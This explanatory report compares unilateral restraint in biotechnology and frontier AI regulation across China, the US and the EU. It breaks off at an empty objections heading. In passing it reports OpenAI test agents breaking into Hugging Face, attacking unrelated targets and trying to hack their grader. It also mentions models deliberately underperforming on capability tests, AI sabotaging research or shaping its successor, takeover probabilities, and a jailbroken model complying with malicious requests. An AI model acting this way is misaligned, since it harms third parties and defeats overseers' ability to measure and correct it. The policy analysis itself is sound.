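China has two routes for testing gene and cell therapies in people. A company that wants to sell a therapy as a drug needs permission for its trials from the drug regulator, the National Medical Products Administration. Approval took about 25 weeks, compared with about 12 in Germany, according to *Lab leader, market ascender*, a report by MERICS, a German research institute on China. On the other route, a hospital treats the therapy as a medical technique and its own doctors run the study, called an investigator-initiated trial. BioCentury's *New rules add rigor while fueling China's gene and cell therapy engine* (2026) credits the speed of these trials with making China a destination for first tests in people. The rules on this second route stayed limited for years. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2025) wrote that the state kept refining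 its drug rules while those on medical techniques fell behind.

The government had tried to fill the gap in 2019. BioWorld's *Chinese regulators issue new rules after CRISPR scandal wake up call* described a draft under which provincial authorities would approve low- and medium-risk studies and national authorities would approve high-risk ones. Six years later, the State Council issued the final version, Order No. 818 (2025), which regulates both clinical research on new biomedical techniques and their later use on patients. The order took effect on 1 May 2026. It covers gene editing, stem cells and CAR-T, according to Zhong Lun's *Regulatory Compliance*.

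Under the order, a top-grade hospital may run a study once it has passed a scientific and an ethics review and filed the study with the National Health Commission, the health ministry, but it may not charge participants. If the results are good, the hospital can ask the commission to approve the treatment for use on patients, and can charge for it once it is approved. Sun Yat-sen University's *China's New Biomedical Regulation Changes the Game* mentions a 20-working-day limit for approval, priority review, and a ban on studies that are illegal or raise major ethical concerns.

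People read the order so differently because of its second stage. Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026) reported that the commission's draft rules would close loopholes through which some institutions had profited from experimental treatment. BioCentury, which still calls these treatments investigational, expects the right to charge to be a powerful incentive to use them. Both can be right, because a hospital can no longer legally sell an unproven treatment by calling it research, but it gains a lawful way to earn money from a therapy that the drug regulator has never licensed. The FDA permits nothing so broad. The closest European equivalent is the hospital exemption, under which a doctor can order a custom-made therapy for an individual patient if the national authority has authorised its manufacture. China is the least strict of the three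 on hospital treatments, although it is now stricter than it was.

### Dangerous pathogens

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is routine, but experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous are controversial. China, the United States and all EU countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but leaves each government to regulate such experiments.

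In the United States, everyone who holds a listed dangerous pathogen must register and pass security checks, even if their work is privately funded. Most other controls apply only to federally funded research. In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It ended federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China and Iran, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended such federally funded research at home until a new policy was ready. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

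The order is unilateral restraint through a funding rule and, as usual with such rules, it does not bind privately funded laboratories. For those it asked only for a strategy, including proposals for new legislation where the government lacked the power to act. The White House science office had 120 days to write the new policy for funded research but missed the September 2025 deadline, so scientists had to guess which experiments counted as dangerous.

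China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, applies to biotechnology research regardless of who funds it. It sorts this research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high- or medium-risk work, and they must obtain approval or file a record. Experiments on highly dangerous microbes need separate approval and a high-containment laboratory, and private individuals may not set up a pathogen laboratory. On paper, these rules are broader than anything in American federal law. But the law does not prohibit gain-of-function research as such, and the public has little way of learning which projects the authorities approve or refuse.

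The EU has no common policy on gain-of-function research, but its rules on worker safety and the contained use of modified microorganisms require laboratories to assess the risk and notify national authorities. The riskiest classes of work also need consent before they begin. In 2012 the Dutch government used export law to require the virologist Ron Fouchier to get a licence before publishing research on how bird flu could spread between mammals. He received the licence and published. This is one of the few cases in which a democratic government has made a biologist ask permission to publish.

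Other rules cover companies that make DNA to order, because a buyer could try to obtain part of a dangerous pathogen by post. Many of the large sellers voluntarily check orders against lists of harmful sequences and verify who the customer is. A 2024 US framework would have required researchers with federal money to buy only from sellers that do so. Trump's May 2025 order called for a revised version within 90 days, and that deadline also passed. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal for a Biotech Act would legally require sellers in the EU to make such checks. China's Biosecurity Law requires buyers of listed equipment and biological agents to register so that officials can trace them, which is different from screening each order. Private buyers in the United States face the fewest obligations, as they do for gain-of-function research.

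### Why the rules differ

Many of these rules followed crises, which differed among the three. In Europe, the first modified soybeans arrived from America in 1996, the same year Britain admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. After that, the public had little trust in official assurances about food, and the EU approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. The United States tightened its pathogen law after the anthrax letters of 2001, and the 2025 order followed years of argument over whether research in Wuhan had caused the Covid-19 pandemic. In China, the SARS virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004, and the state issued its first detailed rules for pathogen laboratories that year. Lawmakers made it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos after the 2018 scandal, and passed the Biosecurity Law during the pandemic.

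Religion and abortion politics explain much of American embryo policy, including its odd form, because opponents of embryo research could win a ban on public money but not on the research itself. The United States is relaxed about modified food, partly because its farmers adopted the technology before a strong opposition had formed. Modified soybeans covered about 17 percent of the American soybean area in 1997, a year after their introduction, and about 68 percent by 2001, according to Agricultural Policy Review's *How Will China's Genetically Modified Soybean Adoption Impact the Soybean Market?*. By then a strict law would have hurt most of the country's soybean growers.

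European farmers had little to lose from strict rules while few of them grew genetically modified crops, but many now fear falling behind. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reported that the main EU farm lobby, Copa-Cogeca, called the 2026 law a "landmark decision". The remaining dispute was largely over patents, since farmers worry that a few seed companies will own the edited traits. AZERTAC's *New rules for biotech crops clear final hurdle in European Parliament* reported that Copa-Cogeca had wanted limits on patents but opposed late amendments for fear of delay, while the German farmers' association backed several of them.

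In China the main argument for modified crops is food security. The country imports most of its soybeans, and South China Morning Post's *China adopts GM technology for corn, soybeans in major food security manoeuvre* links the approvals to worries about the reliability of imports. According to Malaya, homegrown corn would also give Beijing leverage in its tariff dispute with Washington. Public distrust helps to explain why the government has moved so slowly, even though it has the power to approve planting over public objections. Policy became more favorable in 2026, when a five-year farm plan named gene editing as a core agricultural technology for the first time.

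China's industrial policy for biotechnology goes well beyond farming. MERICS reports that China has promoted the field for two decades and spent at least 20 billion yuan (2.6 billion euros) of public money on research in 2023. In 2016 it overtook the United States and the EU as the largest source of influential biotechnology papers, and by 2022 it produced three to four times as many as Europe. Its international patent applications rose from 119 in 2010 to 1,918 in 2023, when the EU had 1,369 and the United States 3,721. That year, 29 percent of new clinical trials involved China and 16 percent involved Europe.

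Loose rules alone do not explain China's rise in biotechnology. MERICS attributes the growth in medicines to steady government funding and to reforms in 2015 and 2017 that raised standards, simplified reviews and accepted foreign trial data, so at least part of the rise came with stricter rules. Rostoum comes close to crediting loose rules in writing that Chinese scientists are "pushing the envelope where others hesitate". The example given, the edited babies of 2018, is a poor one because the researcher went to prison and China then made the act a specific crime. Investigator-initiated trials are better evidence for this view. They may well have helped cell therapy, but they cannot explain China's lead in synthetic biology papers.

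China's research lead has also not yet become a commercial one. China had about 4.8 percent of the global biotechnology market in 2024, compared with 35 percent for the United States and 31 percent for Europe. MERICS attributes much of this gap to Beijing's price controls, which cut the price of new drugs on the public insurance list by 50 to 65 percent on average. The most innovative Chinese companies therefore depend on American and European buyers, who pay more. To sell to them, a developer needs data that the FDA or the European regulator will accept, however quickly Chinese hospitals can test its therapy.

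## The case against restraint by one country

People who oppose unilateral restraint usually argue that somebody else will build the technology anyway, that the country that holds back will lose power and with it a say in the rules, and that the work will pass to less careful people.

### The argument about AI

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, US House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us". Johnson did not object to companies slowing themselves down, according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the same reason, saying "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*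 reports that on 8 September Bessent had said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and that the large US defence budget would not save the country.

Trump repeated the refusal on 26 September, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, saying the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports his view that winning would help to address the risks. Bessent had made a related point to a House committee on 15 September: "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this" (Yeni Şafak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*).

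Anthropic, which wants more safety regulation, published the fullest version of this case in May 2026. Its paper *2028* argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for everyone. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit. The paper also argues that a government can deploy a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it.

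Anthropic cites several figures to support the claim that Chinese developers take less care. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A US government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, against 8 percent for American models. Chinese developers also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone strip out the safeguards. These figures are good evidence about misuse by customers, but weaker evidence about whether a Chinese laboratory would lose control of its own model. Anthropic also competes with the companies it describes.

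Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation, to secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It does not conclude that America should drop its safety rules. It warns that in a close race companies would skip safety tests and governments would hesitate to regulate. Amodei's call for pacing, four months after this paper, is therefore less of a reversal than it seems, because a lead would let America slow down without falling behind.

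### The argument about biology

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which the US Congress created in 2022, uses much the same language. Its 2025 report warned that if China got there first, "no matter how fast we run, we will never catch up", as quoted in Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security*. In June 2026 its chair, Senator Todd Young, called biotechnology "a race we cannot afford to lose". According to IANS's *China outpacing US in biotech race*, the commission's evidence includes faster Chinese approvals and several US-based drug companies that now run their first human trials in China.

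In November the commission analysed 57 licensing deals between Western and Chinese drug companies since the start of 2023. Western companies were buying at earlier stages and paying sooner, so their Chinese partners gained know-how as well as money. The commission sees a danger in depending on China. Ya Libnan's *New alarm in US over China controlling drug supply chains* (2026) describes the commission's hypothetical case, in which Beijing withholds a breakthrough treatment from American patients during a conflict over Taiwan.

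The commission mostly complains about slowness and money, though, and seldom about bans. Its July 2026 report on rare diseases blamed the shrinking American lead on a slow and expensive system of drug development, according to BioSpace's *US 'eroding' lead in rare diseases a matter of national security*. The commission's executive director, Caitlin Frazer, said that the country had struggled to manufacture its own inventions at scale, and BioSpace's *China poses increasing security risk as US biotech innovation edge erodes* also cites cancelled grants and budget cuts. A country can lose ground in all these ways without restraining anything. Moving faster also carries risks. The commission wants the Food and Drug Administration to finalise a scheme that lets companies reuse validated data from one therapy in the next, but the agency revoked the first award under that scheme after a month,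 when three deaths were linked to the company's gene therapy platform.

European plant scientists have made a milder argument. In October 2018, after the EU's top court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the GMO legislation, scientists from more than 75 European research centres endorsed a position paper that warned of a de facto ban. They said European farmers would miss out on hardier and more nutritious crops. They also said that plants with small edits and no foreign DNA were at least as safe as conventionally bred ones. If they are right, Europe's restraint held back useful crops without improving safety, which would be a reason to oppose it even if no other country were competing.

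### The prisoner's dilemma

Many writers present the argument about AI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if neither defects than if both do. Suppose countries A and B must each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain a technology or race to develop it. Higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
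| --- | --- | --- |
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If country B shows restraint, country A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by showing restraint. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. A gets one point more by racing in both cases, so it does not need to guess what B will do. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint.

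Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the racing view with nearly the same table (they give 2 for a mutual race) and stress that only the order of the numbers matters. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. The racing view needs four assumptions: (1) AGI is feasible soon, (2) sole control of it would let a country dominate the others, (3) a country's security therefore depends on who gets it, and (4) a rival is racing or will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the second and fourth.

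In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive each country's incentives by weighing the gains of being first against the perceived risks of hurrying. If the gains are larger, both countries tend to accelerate. If the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat of a catastrophe, however large, would not stop countries from racing. A country would suffer the disaster no matter who caused it, so the disaster does not affect its choice between moving first and moving second, and only the fear of coming second is left. But this holds only if the rival would go ahead in any case. A country whose own hurry adds to the danger still has something to gain by slowing down.

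Others dispute the payoffs assumed in this argument. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would invite great-power war and loss of control. In their view, the problem is trust, because each side would prefer restraint if it could count on the other to do the same.

### How rivals trade safety for speed

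A country can also compete by dropping some precautions and keeping others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a competition among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

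A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on skimping on safety.

Take first the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then pick the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

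- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), which is se, so the team gains εse/µ.
- If it was going to win anyway, its AI is now riskier by ε. That costs it ε/n.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain from a further cut equals the loss, at se/µ = 1/n. The safety level is therefore s = µ/(en), and the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ is at least en. An extra rival raises the danger because each team becomes less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks.

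Next, suppose that every team knows every team's capability, and that the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team will let the leader win as long as s is no more than Δ/e. That is the most safety the leader can choose without the second team undercutting it (up to the maximum of 1), and in a close race it is very little.

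There is also a case in between, in which each team knows only its own capability. With µ set to 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

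In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand. Teams that do know can tell when cutting corners will help them win, while the others must weigh the extra risk against an average chance of winning. The percentages mean little, since the model has a single race, one winner and teams with identical attitudes to safety. But the result about leads supports Anthropic's position, because a leader can be careful with a comfortable margin but not with a rival close behind.

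*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related result for two firms that can change speed. The firm ahead may race to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pause until safety research or its rival catches up. Under some conditions, permanent racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and then pausing in this way is also stable, so the leader does not always have to keep racing.

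### Useless or harmful

The argument that China won't pause supports the claim that restraint is useless, meaning that the danger stays the same. Bessent and Anthropic need the stronger claim that restraint is harmful, because it makes the world more dangerous or leaves the country that holds back worse off. If China would do the same work whatever America does, the displacement rate is zero, because none of the work America gives up moves to China. Any harm would then have to come from a change in who gets there first.

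In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that restrains itself alone gets 0, which assumes that it ends up worse off than if both countries raced. If restraint were merely useless against a racing rival, the country would get 1, the same as in a mutual race. It would then gain from racing only if the rival restrained itself.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues helps separate the two claims. With two teams, no information, µ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose a safety level of one half. If one team adopts complete safety and the other doesn't change, the careful team's chance of winning falls from one half to one eighth and its expected payoff halves, while the probability of disaster falls only from 50 to about 44 percent. If the rival instead sees the commitment and chooses its best reply, it raises its own safety to about 0.82, because it no longer has to take such risks to win. The probability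 of disaster then drops to about 12 percent, mostly because of the rival's reaction, and the careful team's payoff ends up higher than before.

Gan's result in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) falls between these two. In the model, three AI laboratories each put half their computing power into developing stronger models, and the probability of catastrophe is assumed to be 75 percent. If one laboratory cuts that research almost to nothing, the others reduce their share from 50 to 35 percent and the probability falls to 57 percent. A rule binding all three would lower it to 6 percent, so acting alone achieves about 27 percent of the possible reduction. By Gan's formulas, the restrained laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize drops from one in three to roughly one in eighty. With a smaller prize, rivals may respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

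In these examples, restraint by one side reduces the danger, sometimes by very little, and usually leaves that side much worse off. That is a fair reason for a government to refuse, but Johnson gave a different one. The examples don't test the claim about careless rivals, because the rivals in them are all alike. Restraint could increase the danger if the likely winner is much less careful than the team that drops out.

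### Whether there is a race to win

A country that restrains itself alone loses much less if being first brings only a brief advantage. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI has no finish line like the first Moon landing. In their view, a country could win for good only by using a temporary lead to disable its rival permanently, and politicians who want this should say so openly. They also argue that knowledge spreads despite secrecy. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet. The release still showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Abiri (2025) writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

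Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line but argues that a short lead can matter a great deal at the wrong moment. Its own Mythos Preview model could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had defences. Another reply is that AI may soon improve itself, so that a small lead grows into a permanent one. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, and shortages of hardware and electricity, to prevent this, but they concede that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips.

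The evidence on leaks is strong, but it comes from years when the leaders kept advancing and the followers kept learning from them, so it doesn't show how quickly a follower would pass a leader that had stopped. (Estimates of the lead vary, from Anthropic's "at least several months" to Trump's year or more.) Leaks could also help a country that paused and fell behind to catch up, unless the compounding had begun by then. If China can copy an American breakthrough in four months, America could presumably copy a Chinese one.

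Much the same is true of medicine. An American patient can benefit from a Chinese cure as long as China sells it, which is why the commission relies so heavily on the Taiwan scenario. The racing argument is weaker still for gain-of-function research, because it is hard to see what lasting advantage a laboratory would gain by being the first to make a virus spread more easily.

### Rules too light to slow anyone

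Politicians and lobbyists also use the race with China to oppose rules that would hardly slow AI development. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist who cited the race to support a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected. In late September 2026 Johnson warned against any move to "hyper regulate" AI, and called opposition to new data centres "a Chinese psyop", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?*. A duty to publish a safety plan, or to report an accident within 15 days, does not belong in the "restrains" row of the table, because a developer can comply and go on training at full speed.

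Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead. This belief assumes that the lead will last, that the rules significantly slow development, and that the extra speed makes the country safer on balance. Abiri disputes all three assumptions and reports that some companies find clear rules speed up their work by removing uncertainty. The best reply is that small burdens add up. Trump made this objection to 50 different state regimes in his order of December 2025, but it supports having one federal rule rather than none.

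Opponents of a slowdown do accept some limits. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was "that the creators are liable for what they build", and urged it not to exempt AI companies, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, wrote in September that the companies faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and suggested that this was one reason they wanted to slow down, The Straits Times reports. A developer that fears a ruinous lawsuit will probably test a model for longer before releasing it, whatever its Chinese competitors do. Bessent is therefore defending something close to unilateral restraint, although the courts would enforce it after the damage.

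## The case for one country acting first

Supporters of acting first accept that rivals may carry on, but argue that a country with a lead can slow down for a while, use the time to make its technology safer, and still be ahead. Most of them have the United States in mind because it leads China in AI, and the plan they discuss most comes from the head of an American company.

### Amodei's first essay

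Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors. The second was that, during a test, a group of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

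Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability would greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn what goes wrong by studying today's models. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because that year's models could not act coherently on their own or deceive people very effectively.

The plan has three stages, which need not follow in strict order. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators, from a group such as the non-profit METR, roughly the access that its own employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step alone. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express explains that they would need a waiver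 from competition law to do this. In the last stage, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Amodei also sees a limit to how far American companies should slow down. If they slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects could move ahead, which he considers a significant risk to national security (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China and prevent the theft of models. He believes such measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

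OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the essay on the day it appeared and promised to admit evaluators too, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports. Elon Musk said Amodei was right, but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, so withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the attack.

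### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose that the leader is L months ahead, counted in months of normal progress. It slows to a fraction p of its normal speed, while the rival moves at a fraction r of that same speed. The gap shrinks by r − p every month, so the rival draws level after L/(r − p) months. By then the leader has postponed its own progress by

(1 − p) × L/(r − p)

months, which is the time that the slowdown buys. With a lead of six months, the results are:

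| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Months until the rival draws level | Months bought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 100% | 12 | 6 |
| 0% | 50% | 12 | 12 |
| 50% | 75% | 24 | 12 |
| 50% | 50% | never | no limit |

If the rival keeps its full speed, the leader can delay by only as many months as its lead before the rival catches up, whether it stops or slows. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If they slowed alone, they could therefore gain at most one year, the lower end of his "extra year or two". To gain more, either the lead has to grow, which is the purpose of the chip controls, or China has to slow down as well.

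ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to expect that Chinese AI would slow down too. Chinese laboratories distil American models, adopt methods that American laboratories have already proved, and pick up ideas from blog posts or through espionage. With less American work to draw on, they would advance more slowly, so the United States might not need an agreement with China before it regulates. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, which implies that China would advance at roughly half speed.

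But the speeds may not stay constant. If AI begins to accelerate its own development, a few months could matter far more at the end of a slowdown than at the start. The leader also needs to know how large its lead is, and it cannot be sure if the rival keeps its best models secret.

### Theft and setbacks

A rival that steals the leader's models can erase the lead overnight, however fast the leader is moving. For this reason, Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory", citing a 2024 RAND study as evidence that the frontier laboratories are not on course to withstand a hostile state. The AI Futures Project argues that if a company builds a superhuman model before it can protect it, China may have the model soon afterwards. Slowing down while rushing to improve security could therefore leave the United States further ahead when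 such models arrive.

Parrack adds that haste has already caused delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved towards them. A steadier pace might have prevented some of this, but so might better containment at the same speed. The incidents are therefore a stronger argument for taking more care than for slowing down.

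Parrack's main argument is about computing power. The United States has about nine times as much as China, and one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes the American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally good models. On those figures, it could match the Chinese laboratory's research effort with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. The advantage would shrink if China pooled its computing power in one project or if export controls failed, and Parrack considers both cases.

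### Rules that cost little

Many proposed rules would barely reduce the American lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog post, estimates the cost of laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which is mainly the cost of testing models for catastrophic risks. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run such tests, had estimated budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. If a large company spent $25 million on the same work, that would be at most 0.1 percent of the $25 billion or more it would spend training its next big model. People at AI laboratories suggested the figure would be closer to 1 percent with staff and delays included. Outside audits and location checks on chips might add another 1 percent.

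If training costs 2 percent more, a tenfold advantage in computing power falls to about 9.8-fold. Even if that estimate is ten times too low, the advantage stays above eightfold. Selling advanced chips to China could have cut it to about twofold, based on figures that Astral Codex Ten takes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Astral Codex Ten also suggests that safety rules could help the United States, for example by making companies protect their models against spies.

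These figures support the claim that such laws barely slow anybody down, so they do not show that a country could slow down without losing much. They also leave out rules on the use of AI, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. According to the post, that law will probably do more damage, because China hopes to win by applying AI across its economy.

### Four ways to pace at home

The AI Futures Project describes four options that the United States could adopt without China, from the simplest to the most demanding. It wrote the proposals in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on pacing.

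Under a temporary pause, companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. They would keep earning money, and inspectors would have a simple rule to enforce. Companies could still stockpile data for later, and their human researchers could still find ways to run models more cheaply.

The next option sets minimum shares of a company's computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. Since safety work and capability work overlap, companies would have to publish the results of the safety share and most of its code. A company that used its safety share to improve its own models would then pay for the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. The safety share could start at 5 percent while auditors learn how to check it.

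Those shares would slow a company sharply. If an American laboratory had 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese rival but kept only 5 percent of it for capability research, the rival would do more such research by devoting more than about 18 percent of its own computing power to it. The proposal therefore uses up the lead, and the forecasters say the United States should speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

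The government could instead limit the models that companies use to automate their own research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule has the greatest effect when AI is improving itself fastest, and it delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to its own ends. The forecasters recommend either this limit or the minimum shares.

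In principle, the forecasters prefer a ceiling on risk, enforced by several independent assessors. In their example, a full-speed transition from AI that automates all coding to AI that beats top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover. Regulation might cut that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, this means limiting each to a risk of roughly 1 percent per month. (Compounded over 18 months, that comes to about 42 percent, and a slower transition would need a lower monthly limit.) The forecasters call this limit "enormously high". They also warn that companies would press the assessors for lenient estimates, and that a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked.

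A domestic system could later serve as the basis for a treaty. Auditors would learn how to check computing shares, and China might follow because it also wants AI to be safe. Even if it did not, American officials would have working methods to offer when conditions changed. Some of those methods would need strengthening, since a treaty must deal with secret data centres and use auditors both governments accept. The forecasters agree that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. They disagree on whether it should begin now, though all would pilot a moderate version immediately.

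### Amodei's second essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) added an outline for a law and steps that Anthropic would take by itself. Amodei justifies acting alone by what he calls a "race to the top", in which a company wins recruits and customers by being careful and its competitors copy it. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

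The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises its five elements. Companies would assess risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally. The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block releases and internal training. Evaluators would be embedded in the companies. A much stronger model could help to improve the next one only after a waiting period, which Amodei proposes should last 60 to 90 days. Training or deployment would stop at set thresholds if safety had not kept up.

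During its own 14-day waiting period, Anthropic will use a new frontier model for safety and security work but not for research that makes later models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said no incident prompted this six-week delay. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, and the company has paused general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

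A waiting period adds at most its own length to each generation of models, because researchers can keep working with older models in the meantime. With two generations a year, a 14-day wait would delay development by at most four weeks a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by four to six months. The AI Futures Project's suggested nine-month limit would be a much stricter version of the same idea.

Thresholds also need a way to measure capability. According to Parekh, Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure, perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might game any particular measure, for example by deliberately making their models underperform in tests, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this.

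### Moratoria in biology

Biologists have also halted their own work to give others time to write rules, as genetic engineers did before the Asilomar conference of 1975. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers suspended experiments that could make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days so that governments and scientific bodies could discuss the risks, but the pause lasted a year. When it ended, the researchers said work should resume only in countries that had decided the conditions for it. Scientists in the United States, and those abroad with American funding, had to wait longer because the US government had not finished its rules.

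In 2019, after gene-edited twins were born in China, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a moratorium, perhaps for five years, on clinical uses of heritable genome editing. Laboratory research would continue. Countries would use the time to discuss safety and ethics, and each could then decide for itself whether to allow clinical uses, after giving public notice.

The flu pause is good evidence that a voluntary delay can lead to rules, but weaker evidence for restraint by one country, because the signatories came from several countries and included the heads of both laboratories that had done the disputed experiments. They also had no customers to lose to competitors during the pause.

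### Objections and replies

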